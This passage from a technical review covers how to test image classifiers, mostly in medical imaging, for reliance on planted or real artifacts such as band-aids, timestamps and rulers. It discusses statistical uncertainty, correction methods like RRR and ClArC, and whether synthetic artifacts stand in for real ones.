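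Pahde and colleagues trained nine image networks without planted artifacts but did not report the reference control. Their table lists these networks' clean scores and has dashes in place of the biased scores. Testing the networks on the biased set would have taken no further training. This matters most for the microscope-like circle, because real dark borders are common in ISIC 2019. The black frames that Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted raised false alarms by 22 points in a network trained without planted artifacts. So some of the rise in ResNet50's false positives from 2% to 85% may come from the real borders or from the edit, although a 22-point effect would leave most of the rise unexplained.

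Yang and colleagues included networks trained only on unaltered images. These networks also lost some accuracy when a pattern was added to the test images, especially with the strongest noise, so the pattern planted in training doesn't explain the whole loss in the other networks. Their biased set leaves out the target class, so accuracy on it can fall to zero. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed with the number of altered training images. Across all their networks, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on digits, between 85.9% and 90.3% on clothing and between 87.6% and 89.3% on everyday objects.

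A flip rate also needs a baseline. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs and varied how strongly the diagnosis correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam. This correlation is realistic, because patients too ill to stand are more often imaged lying down, with the beam entering from the front. They then used a generative model to redraw each test image as if the beam had come from the other side. The diagnosis changed in 11% of images for the baseline classifier, which was trained without the correlation, and in 47% for the one trained with the strongest correlation. On real images, all ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84.

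The 11% can't come from a planted correlation, because that classifier's training data had none. The generator may have altered the fluid itself in some images. In a check of the generator, a separate classifier found the original diagnosis in only 73% of the images after a change of view, though it may have misclassified some of them. The increase from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the 47% alone.

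### Networks with a known answer

One reference network shows how much accuracy a network can lose without the shortcut, but another network trained the same way might lose more or less. To set a cutoff for the gap, a tester needs several networks that certainly rely on the artifact and several that don't.

Adebayo and colleagues used their spurious score to separate networks that rely on an artifact from normal ones, so that they could test whether explanation tools such as heatmaps distinguish the two. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on an artifact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts. Networks that score between these cutoffs belong to neither group. Judging by the rise in false positives,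 all three HyperKvasir networks from Pahde and colleagues would probably fall into that middle range, although each clearly responded to the timestamp.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained many more networks for a similar purpose. For each of three planted artifacts (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 networks with the artifact and 100 without it on simple computer-generated shapes, each starting from different random weights. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing. When the artifact was the small square and the explanations were heatmaps, the classifier was 80% accurate on one set of shapes and 100% accurate on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

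The same design would work for the accuracy gap. The tester measures the gap in both groups of networks, chooses a cutoff using part of each group and checks it on the rest. Even with 30 held-out artifact-free networks, the check is fairly rough. If none of them exceeds the cutoff, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Training 200 networks also takes much less computation for small generated shapes than for medical images, where five networks of each kind may be more realistic.

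### Uncertainty from the test images

The tester also needs to know how much the gap would vary with a different sample of images. The two accuracies come from the same cases, so the usual formula for comparing two independent groups doesn't apply. The standard error of the gap depends on *b* and *c*, the numbers of images that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right:

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

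The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times this value. McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether there is a gap at all. Without a real effect, an image whose correctness changes should be as likely to go one way as the other. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If *b* + *c* is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

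Suppose accuracy on 2,500 images falls from 85% to 84%. The same one-point gap can come from very different numbers of changes:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Gap with 95% margin | McNemar's χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 1.0 ± 0.6 points | 11.4 | 0.0007 |
| 190 | 165 | 1.0 ± 1.5 points | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The formula for independent groups would give a margin of 2.0 points in both cases and miss the effect in the first row.

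This source of uncertainty hardly matters when the gap is large. Pahde and colleagues had about 2,533 test images from ISIC 2019. They don't publish *b* and *c* for ResNet50, but the two accuracies limit their possible values. A gap of 59 points means *b* exceeds *c* by about 1,494, and *c* can't be larger than the 329 errors on the clean set. The margin of error is 1.9 points if *c* is 0 and 2.8 points if *c* is 329.

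McNemar's test on correct and incorrect predictions can miss the same shifts in predictions that the accuracy gap misses. In the band-aid example, 90 images went from correct to incorrect and 90 went from incorrect to correct, so χ² is zero. To test whether the artifact pushes predictions towards the target class, the tester should count the images that switch to that class and the images that switch away from it. Those counts are 180 and 0, and the same formula gives χ² = 180.

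There is no equally simple formula for the confidence interval of the rescaled gap or of a loss corrected with a sham, but a bootstrap can estimate both. The program draws 2,500 cases at random with replacement from the 2,500 in the test set, so some appear several times and others not at all. Whenever a case is drawn, its clean, biased and sham versions must all be included. The program then calculates the score and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval.

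The bootstrap should draw patients rather than individual images if the dataset includes patient IDs. PTB-XL's 21,837 recordings come from 18,885 people, and CheXpert has more than three radiographs per patient on average. If the bootstrap treats images of the same person as independent, the interval will be too narrow. It will also be too narrow if one donor image supplied the band-aid for many test images and the bootstrap treats those images as independent. The tester can check for this by drawing donors at random as well.

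### Uncertainty from training

None of these calculations account for differences between training runs. Two networks with the same design and data can rely on an artifact to different degrees, because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. To learn about a training method, the researcher has to train several networks and treat each as one observation.

Suppose five networks trained with a rarely planted artifact have accuracy gaps of 14, 3, 9, 21 and 8 points, and five trained without it have gaps of 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2. The averages are 11 and 4. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally:

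t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂ )

Here *m* is a group's average, *s*² its variance and *k* the number of networks. The variances are 46.5 and 2.5, so t = 7 / √(9.3 + 0.5) = 2.2. With so few networks, the 95% interval for the difference is 7 ± 8.4 points. This includes zero, so the artifact may have made no difference on average, even if the test images measure each network's gap to within a point or two. The network that lost 21 points may still have a serious shortcut.

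Yang and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and reported standard errors. They also used Welch's test in an experiment with natural backgrounds instead of inserted patterns. They removed all training images with one background, such as autumn scenery, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the networks misclassify significantly more of the other objects with that background.

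Pahde and colleagues give one value for each combination of network and dataset, with no measure of spread. When they fine-tuned the baseline networks again without any correction, the figures changed slightly, with ResNet50's biased accuracy at 62% instead of 60% on HyperKvasir and 44% instead of 42% on CheXpert. Networks trained from different random starts could differ more. A hospital deciding whether to use one finished network needs only the uncertainty from the test images, but showing that a type of network or a planting rate leads to a shortcut also requires repeated training runs.

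## Testing whether a correction removed the shortcut

A correction method changes a trained network so that it relies less on a known artifact. To judge a method, the tester measures the network's accuracy on the clean and biased sets before and after the correction. If the method works, accuracy on the biased set rises towards accuracy on the clean set, which stays about the same.

Many corrections involve further training, which can change accuracy by itself. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues therefore compared each corrected network with one they had trained further in the ordinary way, which we call the uncorrected network.

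### Four ways to correct a network

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) continues training with a penalty for using the artifact's pixels:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

penalty = (m ∘ ∇ₓ log f(x))², summed over all pixels

Here *f(x)* is the network's output for image *x*, and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Multiplying by the artifact mask *m* keeps the gradient only at the artifact's pixels. λ is the weight of the penalty.

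RR-ClArC replaces the mask with the artifact's CAV, *h*. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced it with this penalty:

penalty = (∇ₐ f(x) · h)²

The gradient is now taken with respect to the activations *a* of one layer, so the penalty is large when a small step along the CAV would change the output. The method requires only labels showing which images contain the artifact, so it also works for artifacts without an outline, such as raised brightness. The layers up to the CAV must stay fixed during training, because changing them would change the direction that represents the artifact.

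P-ClArC needs no further training. Each time the network makes a prediction, the program removes the part of the activations that lies along the CAV and puts the average for artifact-free images, *ā*, in its place:

a′ = a − h (h · (a − ā))

Suppose a layer has two channels, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and the average activations are (1, 1). An image with a band-aid has activations of (5, 4). These exceed the average by 5 along the CAV, so the program subtracts (4, 3) and leaves (1, 1). But the program also changes a clean image's activations from (3, 1) to (1.72, 0.04).

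The reactive version, from Bareeva and colleagues, limits this side effect by making the correction conditional:

a′ = a − h (h · (a − ā)) if the condition holds, otherwise a′ = a

The condition can be that a detector finds the artifact, that the network predicts the class linked to the artifact, or both.

### What the corrections achieved

The table gives the 2025 results for the microscope-like circle that Pahde and colleagues inserted into melanoma images from ISIC 2019. The estimated masks come from applying Otsu's threshold to heatmaps.

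| Correction | VGG16, clean | VGG16, biased | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, biased | Vision transformer, clean | Vision transformer, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 25% | 87% | 28% | 81% | 27% |
| RRR, true masks | 82% | 73% | 84% | 51% | 77% | 59% |
| RRR, estimated masks | 81% | 73% | 87% | 43% | – | – |
| RR-ClArC | 82% | 64% | 86% | 76% | 81% | 31% |
| P-ClArC | 42% | 58% | 82% | 59% | 81% | 30% |
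| Reactive P-ClArC | 84% | 59% | 87% | 60% | 81% | 30% |

No method was best for all three networks. RR-ClArC raised ResNet50's accuracy on the biased set from 28% to 76% and lowered its accuracy on the clean set by one percentage point, but it did little for the vision transformer. RRR worked best on VGG16 and the transformer.

A report on a correction should give accuracy both with and without the inserted artifact, because the gap alone can make a harmful correction look successful. P-ClArC on VGG16 changed the gap from 60 points to −16, but it also halved accuracy on clean images. A clinic would be better off with the uncorrected network for any patient whose image has no circle.

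Pahde and colleagues attribute such losses to collateral damage, in which the correction also suppresses valid features that share the CAV's direction. Bareeva and colleagues found this overlap in ISIC 2019, where the CAVs for real artifacts were not perpendicular to the directions that represent the diagnoses. The reactive version avoids most of the damage because it does not alter most clean images. On VGG16, it kept 84% accuracy on the clean set and reached 59% on the biased set.

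A reactive correction helps only when its trigger activates it. When Bareeva and colleagues added light reflections to every test image, VGG16's accuracy was 20% without a correction and 57% when P-ClArC was always on. Accuracy was only 28% when P-ClArC was triggered by a reflection detector, and 48% when it was triggered by the predicted class. A test set with inserted reflections therefore tests the detector and the correction together. If an inserted reflection looks unlike a real one, the detector may miss it, and the result will understate how well the correction would work on real reflections.

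The two RRR rows show the effect of mask quality. The estimated masks cover mainly the border of the circle, but on VGG16 they worked as well as the true masks, possibly because this network used only the border. On ResNet50, true masks gave 51% and estimated masks gave 43%. Some of that difference may come from the choice of λ or from chance, because the researchers chose λ separately for each kind of mask and report one result for each.

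Overall accuracy on the clean set can stay stable while accuracy on a few classes falls. Dreyer and colleagues inserted a timestamp into ImageNet photographs of one class, tench (a fish). P-ClArC barely changed VGG16's overall accuracy on clean images, from 68.7% to 68.3%, but accuracy dropped significantly on classes that legitimately use similar features, such as digital clocks and scoreboards. RR-ClArC avoided this drop when the researchers applied its penalty only to the output for tench. The tester should therefore check clean accuracy class by class, starting with classes for which features like the artifact are valid.

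How much a correction can improve a classifier also depends on how strong the shortcut was. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied the correlation between two labels in a dataset of altered handwritten digits and tested the networks on images with the correlation reversed. When up to 85% of the training images with one label also had the other, the correction methods gained little over ordinary training. At 98%, the best ones raised AUC by about 25 to 30 points. If a method gains little in a test with a weak shortcut, there may have been little to correct.

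### Artifact relevance and the TCAV score

Researchers often report two other measures beside accuracy. Artifact relevance is the share of a relevance heatmap that falls inside the artifact mask.

Zero isn't always the right target for this measure. If a mask covers 30% of the image, an evenly spread heatmap has 30% of its relevance inside the mask, whatever the network has learned. The score of a network that never trained on the artifact would be a fairer target.

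The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") uses the sensitivity of the output to the CAV:

s(x) = ∇ₐ f(x) · h

TCAV = share of images containing the artifact for which s(x) > 0

A score near 1 means that a small step towards the artifact almost always raises the output for the chosen class, and a score near 0 means that such a step almost always lowers that output. At 0.5, the effect has no consistent direction. Pahde and colleagues report the distance from 0.5, so their values run from 0 to 0.5 and lower is better.

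Dreyer and colleagues point out that TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity, not its size. If the sensitivity is 0.001 for every image, the score is 1, even though the artifact hardly affects the model's output. If it is 5 for half of the images and −5 for the other half, the score is 0.5, even though the artifact affects the output strongly. Pahde and colleagues therefore report the sensitivity itself for the vision transformer.

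### When the measures disagree

Both measures can change differently from the network's errors. The last two columns give the values before and after the correction. A-ClArC, which appears in two rows, adds the CAV to every image's activations during further training so that the network learns to ignore it.

| Network and artifact | Correction | Performance with the artifact | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
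| Vision transformer, microscope circle | RR-ClArC | Accuracy 27% → 31% | Sensitivity 1.47 → 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, microscope circle | RRR | Accuracy 27% → 59% | Sensitivity 1.47 → 0.24 |
| EfficientNet-B0, planted text in skin images | A-ClArC | Accuracy 30% → 79% | Artifact relevance 64% → 66% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp in ImageNet | A-ClArC | Accuracy 53% → 70% | TCAV score 0.99 → 0.90 |
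| XResNet1d50, noise in heart recordings | P-ClArC | False positives 43% → 2% | TCAV distance from 0.5: 0.06 → 0.10 |

On the vision transformer, RR-ClArC removed all measurable sensitivity to the CAV, but the circle still caused nearly as many errors as before. RRR left some sensitivity but prevented far more errors, so ranking the two corrections by sensitivity would favor the less effective one.

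One possible explanation is that the CAV doesn't match how the circle changes the activations. Suppose the CAV is (1, 0), but the circle changes the activations by (2, 3). If the melanoma output weights the two channels by 1.5 and 1, the circle raises it by 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 6. RR-ClArC can bring the sensitivity to zero by changing the first weight from 1.5 to 0. The circle still raises the output by 3 through the second channel, which may be enough to change the diagnosis.

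The P-ClArC result supports this explanation. P-ClArC removes the CAV direction completely, but the transformer's accuracy on the biased set reached only 30%. If most of the circle's effect had been along that direction, removing it should have raised accuracy much more.

The weight of the penalty is a less likely cause. Pahde and colleagues set λ to 10 for the transformer, apparently the lowest value they tried, and to 10 billion for VGG16. But the transformer's sensitivity had already reached 0.00 with λ at 10, so a higher weight could have removed little more.

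The gradient also describes only a very small step from the current activations, whereas inserting a whole circle is a large one. When more nonlinear layers follow a layer, the output can be flat near the original image and still change sharply further away.

Artifact relevance can also mislead by staying high. In the third row, A-ClArC prevented most of the errors, but the heatmaps still put about two thirds of their relevance on the text. Pahde and colleagues suggest in *Reveal to Revise* that ClArC methods encourage the network to develop other strategies without directly penalizing its use of the artifact. The network may still process the text but base its answer on other evidence.

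Some measures are also more independent of the correction than others. RR-ClArC penalizes the square of the sensitivity, so a low sensitivity afterwards mainly confirms that training minimized the penalty. RRR is similarly related to artifact relevance, because both concern the influence of the artifact's pixels. Accuracy on the biased set is a more independent check on both corrections.

Accuracy and false positives on the biased set show most directly whether the artifact still causes errors, which is what matters when deciding whether to use the network. The other two measures are more useful for working out why a correction failed. If the sensitivity is zero but the false positives remain, the tester should try a different CAV or layer. If RRR has barely changed the artifact relevance, the penalty has not worked. This happened on ResNet50, where the relevance on the circle fell only from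 55% to 53% with true masks, compared with 45% to 5% on VGG16.

### Tuning and testing on the same artifact

A correction might stop timestamps in white digits from affecting a network's predictions but leave the effect of yellow ones intact. If the biased test set contains only white timestamps, the correction would appear completely successful.

Pahde and colleagues chose λ on a validation set, kept separate from the training and test images, and reported the results on the test images. This protects against a λ that happens to suit a few patients. But the chosen λ could still suit only the planted artifact, because the correction, the choice of λ and the test all used the same one, and the search covered up to 24 values of λ for each network.

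*Stable but Wrong* (2026) matched the test even more closely to the correction. A network had learned to associate a small patch with automobiles. The researchers corrected it with a few additional training images, about half of which showed other objects with the same patch and the right label. They then added the patch to 9,000 test images of other objects and measured how many predictions changed (the flip rate). With 50 correction images, this training reduced the flip rate by 14.6 percentage points more than a matched control without the patch. The test used the same patch as the correction but different images, so the result is good evidence that the network became less sensitive to this patch, but little evidence about how it would respond to a patch of another colour or shape.

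To find out whether a correction extends further, the tester can hold out variants of the artifact as well as images:

1. Divide the donor images into three groups, one for making the CAV and masks, one for choosing λ and one for the final test.
2. Keep some kinds of artifact for the final test only, such as band-aids of one colour or timestamps in one font.
3. Insert the held-out variants into the test images and run the uncorrected network first, to check that they affect it.
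4. Choose the correction and λ, then run the final test once.

The third step matters because a network can't recover from a variant that never misled it. A useful number is the share of the lost accuracy that the correction recovers:

recovered share = (biased accuracy after − biased accuracy before) / (clean accuracy before − biased accuracy before)

In this invented example, the uncorrected network has 90% accuracy on the clean set:

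| Timestamp in the test | Biased accuracy before | Biased accuracy after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the correction | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| New font | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| New colour | 45% | 81% | 80% |
| New position | 88% | 89% | 50% |

The correction extends to new colours but not to the new font. The tester can learn almost nothing from the last row, because the uncorrected network lost only two points when the timestamp moved. By the same formula, RR-ClArC recovered 81% of ResNet50's lost accuracy on the planted circle, but the figure for a circle of another width or shade is unknown.

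Held-out variants also reveal overcorrection. For example, a network that once treated a circle as a sign of melanoma could learn to treat it as a sign of a harmless mole. The tester would notice this reversal only by including melanomas in the biased set and counting the predictions that switch away from the target class. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a similar reversal in some reward models, which score the answers of language models. After aggressive correction of a length bias, these models had the opposite bias and their scores were less accurate.

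### Several shortcuts at once

Real datasets usually contain more than one artifact, and removing one shortcut can lead the network to rely more on another. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used RRR to correct a VGG16 network for three real artifacts in ISIC 2019, one after another. They kept each penalty in place during later rounds so that the network wouldn't relearn the earlier shortcuts.

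| Corrected so far | Relevance: skin marker | Relevance: band-aid | Relevance: ruler | Biased accuracy: skin marker | Biased accuracy: band-aid | Biased accuracy: ruler | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Skin marker | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| + band-aid | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
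| + ruler | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

No correction clearly worsened the results for another artifact. The first correction even reduced the relevance on band-aids and rulers, perhaps because the network represents these artifacts with overlapping features. The setbacks were small, such as the ruler's 0.3 points in the first round, which is about eight of roughly 2,500 test images.

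The three rounds of correction changed the heatmaps much more than the predictions. Relevance on band-aids and rulers fell by about two thirds, but the difference between accuracy on original and biased images shrank by only about a third, from 8.6 to 5.4 points for band-aids and from 11.4 to 8.1 for rulers. For skin markers, it fell from 8.3 to 7.5 points. Some of the remaining difference may come from artifacts that cover the lesion, which no correction can repair.

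Pahde and colleagues found no new shortcuts after the three rounds, but they had retrained only the network's last layers. They warn that new shortcuts might appear if more of the network changes.

In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues published *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, whose test sets include ImageNet-W, a set of ImageNet photographs with an added watermark. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, they found that correcting a shortcut for which they had labels made networks rely more on an unlabelled one than ordinary training did. A tester who checked only the labelled shortcut would have missed this harm.

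*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses UrbanCars, another dataset from that study. Each image combines a car with a background and a second object, both of which correlate with the car's type. The table gives accuracy on images that follow the training correlations, then the percentage points lost when the background, the object or both conflict with the car's type. All values are averages over three training runs.

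| Method | Usual accuracy | Lost: background | Lost: object | Lost: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Peel, with a hand-made list | 97.3% | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

With Sebra, the loss was smaller for the background and larger for the object, which is the pattern Li and colleagues warned about. But Sebra's results varied a lot between runs, so the larger object loss may be due to chance. ShortcutProbe and Peel reduced all three losses, so reducing one shortcut does not always increase another. Peel had the advantage of a handmade list of shortcuts, which a tester may not have for a new medical dataset.

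The first row matters most for designing a test. Ordinary training lost about 8 points when one cue was misleading and about 10 when the other was, but 61 when both were. When only one cue is misleading, the other still points to the right answer and hides much of the problem. A tester who inserts one artifact at a time could therefore conclude that a network is fairly robust when it isn't.

Correcting many artifacts together can lower accuracy on clean images. Bareeva and colleagues planted ten kinds of background object in computer-generated pictures of birds and used P-ClArC to suppress all ten directions. VGG16's accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 5%, while the reactive version kept it at 92%. With three real artifacts in ISIC 2019, P-ClArC lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy from 83% to 61%, and the reactive version again left it almost unchanged.

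The safest procedure is to build a biased set for every known artifact before the first correction and rerun all the sets after each correction. Three artifacts need seven sets if the tester includes every combination. The tester should prioritize combinations whose artifacts push the prediction towards the same class, because artifacts with opposite effects can cancel out, as when a band-aid suggests a harmless mole and a ruler suggests melanoma. After the last correction, the tester should also repeat the search for unknown artifacts, since the corrected network may have started to use a shortcut that wasn't on the original list.

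## Whether a synthetic artifact can stand in for a real one

Many of the correction results so far come from planted artifacts, such as the microscope-like circle. A hospital needs to know whether a method that works on the circle would also work on the band-aids and rulers in its own images.

### How planted artifacts differ from real ones

A planted artifact usually looks much the same in every image. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues varied the size, position and rotation of their planted text, but not its wording. Real band-aids also vary in colour, shape and texture. A uniform artifact is easier to learn, and the copy in the test matches the copies in training, so the accuracy gap will tend to be larger than for a real artifact. Uniformity also makes a correction look better. One CAV can describe an artifact that changes the activations in much the same way each time, whereas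 band-aids of many colours might need several.

Most planted artifacts also stand out from the rest of the picture. Networks tend to use a spurious correlation when it is simpler to learn than the intended task, as Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun explain in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), so high contrast should widen the gap too. High contrast could make the shortcut easier or harder to correct. A bold mark is easy to locate and mask, but the network may depend on it so heavily that a correction strong enough for a faint real artifact fails.

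The researcher also chooses how strongly a planted artifact correlates with the label. The test exaggerates the shortcut if this correlation is stronger than the real one, and hides it if it is weaker. A method can seem to work at one strength but not at another. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) tested this with language models that had to judge how the second sentence in a pair relates to the first. The researchers attached a label to the second sentence. In training, it was the correct label with probability *p* and a random one otherwise. In the test, it was always random.

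| Probability *p* | Ordinary training | InterpoLL, the paper's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.4 | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 60.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.8 | 55.9% | 72.9% |

A researcher who tried only *p* = 0.4 would conclude that the method does nothing. At 0.8, it gains 17 points.

Finally, a planted artifact is independent of the patient. A program that adds text to randomly chosen melanoma images creates no link between the text and the patient's age, the clinic or the size of the lesion. Real band-aids may be correlated with all of these. If a network has learned the whole combination, pasting in the band-aid alone reproduces only part of the shortcut, so the test understates its effect. A network can also stop using a planted artifact without losing anything useful, so tests with planted artifacts will tend to understate the damage done by correcting for a real one.

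### Band-aids and planted text in the same study

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) has the most direct comparison. Pahde and colleagues trained three kinds of network on ISIC 2019 as collected and tested them with band-aids pasted into the test images. They also trained the same three kinds with text added to 10% of the melanoma images and tested them with the text in every image. The last column applies the rescaled gap to their results to account for the size of the target class.

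| Network | Artifact | Original accuracy | Biased accuracy | Accuracy gap | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Band-aid | 80.1% | 71.5% | 8.6 points | 0.29 |
| VGG-16 | Planted text | 86.9% | 19.1% | 67.8 points | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18 | Band-aid | 83.3% | 76.8% | 6.5 points | 0.20 |
| ResNet-18 | Planted text | 89.5% | 35.6% | 53.9 points | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 85.4% | 80.1% | 5.3 points | 0.15 |
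| EfficientNet-B0 | Planted text | 90.8% | 30.2% | 60.6 points | 0.83 |

For VGG-16, the text appears to reduce accuracy about eight times as much as the band-aid does. But accuracy can fall further with the text, because its target class, melanoma, makes up only 18% of ISIC 2019, while ordinary moles, the target class for band-aids, make up about 51%. Rescaling to account for this difference lowers the ratio from about 8 to about 3 for VGG-16, from 8 to about 4 for ResNet-18, and from 11 to about 5 for EfficientNet-B0.

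The text still had a much larger effect on all three networks, but perhaps not only because it was synthetic. The networks trained with the text were also 5 to 7 points more accurate on the original test images. Text in a tenth of the melanomas could account for at most 1.8 of those points, so the two groups of networks probably differed in some other way too.

The networks may also have failed to recognise some of the pasted band-aids. Bareeva and colleagues found that the effect of pasted band-aids matched that of real ones best in VGG16 and worst in EfficientNet-B0, and the rescaled gaps for band-aids follow the same order. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but the band-aid results may understate the effect of real band-aids.

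### Whether the same corrections win

A researcher who plants an artifact to choose between correction methods needs only the ranking of the methods to match, not the gaps. Pahde and colleagues corrected the networks for each artifact in up to four ways. Three of these, RRR, P-ClArC and A-ClArC, appeared in the previous section. The fourth, CDEP, by Rieger and colleagues, penalizes use of the artifact's pixels as RRR does, but measures their contribution during the forward pass instead of using a gradient.

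The table gives accuracy on the biased set.

| Correction | VGG-16, band-aid | VGG-16, text | ResNet-18, band-aid | ResNet-18, text | EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | EfficientNet-B0, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 19.1% | 76.8% | 35.6% | 80.1% | 30.2% |
| RRR | 74.4% | 32.4% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 80.1% | 65.9% |
| CDEP | 72.3% | 18.9% | 77.5% | 59.4% | – | – |
| P-ClArC | 73.0% | 19.1% | 75.9% | 34.4% | 80.4% | 29.8% |
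| A-ClArC | 73.1% | 21.0% | 76.2% | 45.3% | 80.1% | 79.4% |

The results for the two artifacts differ most on EfficientNet-B0, where A-ClArC recovered 81% of the accuracy lost to the text and none of the accuracy lost to the band-aid. On VGG-16, however, the four corrections ranked in the same order for both artifacts, and on ResNet-18 only the top two swapped ranks.

The band-aid rankings depend on very small differences. On ResNet-18, CDEP and RRR differ by 0.4 points, or about ten test images. By McNemar's test, that difference would be significant only if no more than about 26 images were classified correctly under just one of the two corrections.

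There may also have been little to correct, especially if most of the 5.3 points that EfficientNet-B0 lost came from covered lesions. Whether RRR appears to help also depends on the measure, since it left EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the band-aid set at 80.1% but raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.2% to 74.0%.

### The "L" marker

The bone-age experiments in the same study make the answer less clear. The real artifact was the letter "L" beside the hand, and the synthetic one was text added to half of the X-rays from the youngest age group.

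| Correction | VGG-16, "L" | VGG-16, text | ResNet-18, "L" | ResNet-18, text | EfficientNet-B0, "L" | EfficientNet-B0, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original images | 78.6% | 80.3% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 78.1% | 81.4% |
| None, biased images | 62.2% | 13.6% | 66.6% | 64.9% | 73.6% | 60.3% |
| RRR, biased images | 65.7% | 58.5% | 68.9% | 68.0% | 74.3% | 65.5% |
| CDEP, biased images | 63.9% | 23.4% | 66.6% | 64.0% | – | – |
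| P-ClArC, biased images | 62.6% | 25.0% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| A-ClArC, biased images | 64.2% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 72.9% | 64.9% |

On ResNet-18, the planted text lowered accuracy by 14.3 points and the real "L" lowered it by 9.3, so a planted artifact doesn't always have a much larger effect than a real one. A-ClArC recovered 84% of the accuracy lost to the "L" but only 19% of the accuracy lost to the text.

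Suppressing the two artifacts also had different side effects. P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's accuracy on original images from 80.3% to 58.8% when it suppressed the text, but caused no such drop when it suppressed the "L". A researcher who had tested only the text would have rejected a correction that was harmless, though not very useful, for the real artifact.

Across both datasets, the same method ranked first for the real and the planted artifact in only two of six comparisons. But in all four comparisons with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the same two methods ranked in the top two for both artifacts. If the rankings were unrelated, each comparison would have about a one in six chance of this result. Tests with a planted artifact may therefore help to shortlist methods, even if they can't identify the best one.

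One study of this size can't settle the question. It tested three network types, reported one result for each setting, and had about 1,261 X-rays in the bone-age test set. The real and planted artifacts also differed in several ways at once, including the class they accompanied. Because Pahde and colleagues retrained only the last layer, a failure may reflect that limit. They suggest this for VGG-16 on skin images, where the text signal seemed too strong for retraining the last layer to produce another strategy.

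### Newer image studies

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested the same correction methods on three datasets with planted shortcuts and three real ones. Their own method, R4, extends RRR. An RRR penalty makes the output insensitive to the artifact's pixels in the training image itself, but the output may become sensitive again if the artifact changes slightly. R4 penalizes the worst case within a range of changes:

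penalty = max ‖m ∘ ∇ₓ f(x + m ∘ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The artifact mask *m* restricts the changes to the artifact's pixels, and ε limits their size. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes, Adv-R4 searches step by step for a bad one, and Cert-R4 calculates an upper bound on the maximum.

Four of the datasets allow a full comparison. Decoy-MNIST and DecoyDERM contain small images of digits and skin lesions with artificial marks added, while ISIC and Plant contain real artifacts. The table gives accuracy on the predefined group of images where the network was least accurate. Smooth-RRR uses a smoothed gradient, and IBP-Ex limits how much the output can change when the artifact's pixels change.

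| Method | Decoy-MNIST | DecoyDERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Smooth-RRR | 85.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7% | 67.5% | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

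Every correction beat ordinary training on all four datasets, and Cert-R4 came first on three and second on ISIC. The order was less stable in the middle of the table. IBP-Ex ranked last of the seven corrections on both datasets with planted artifacts but fourth on both with real ones.

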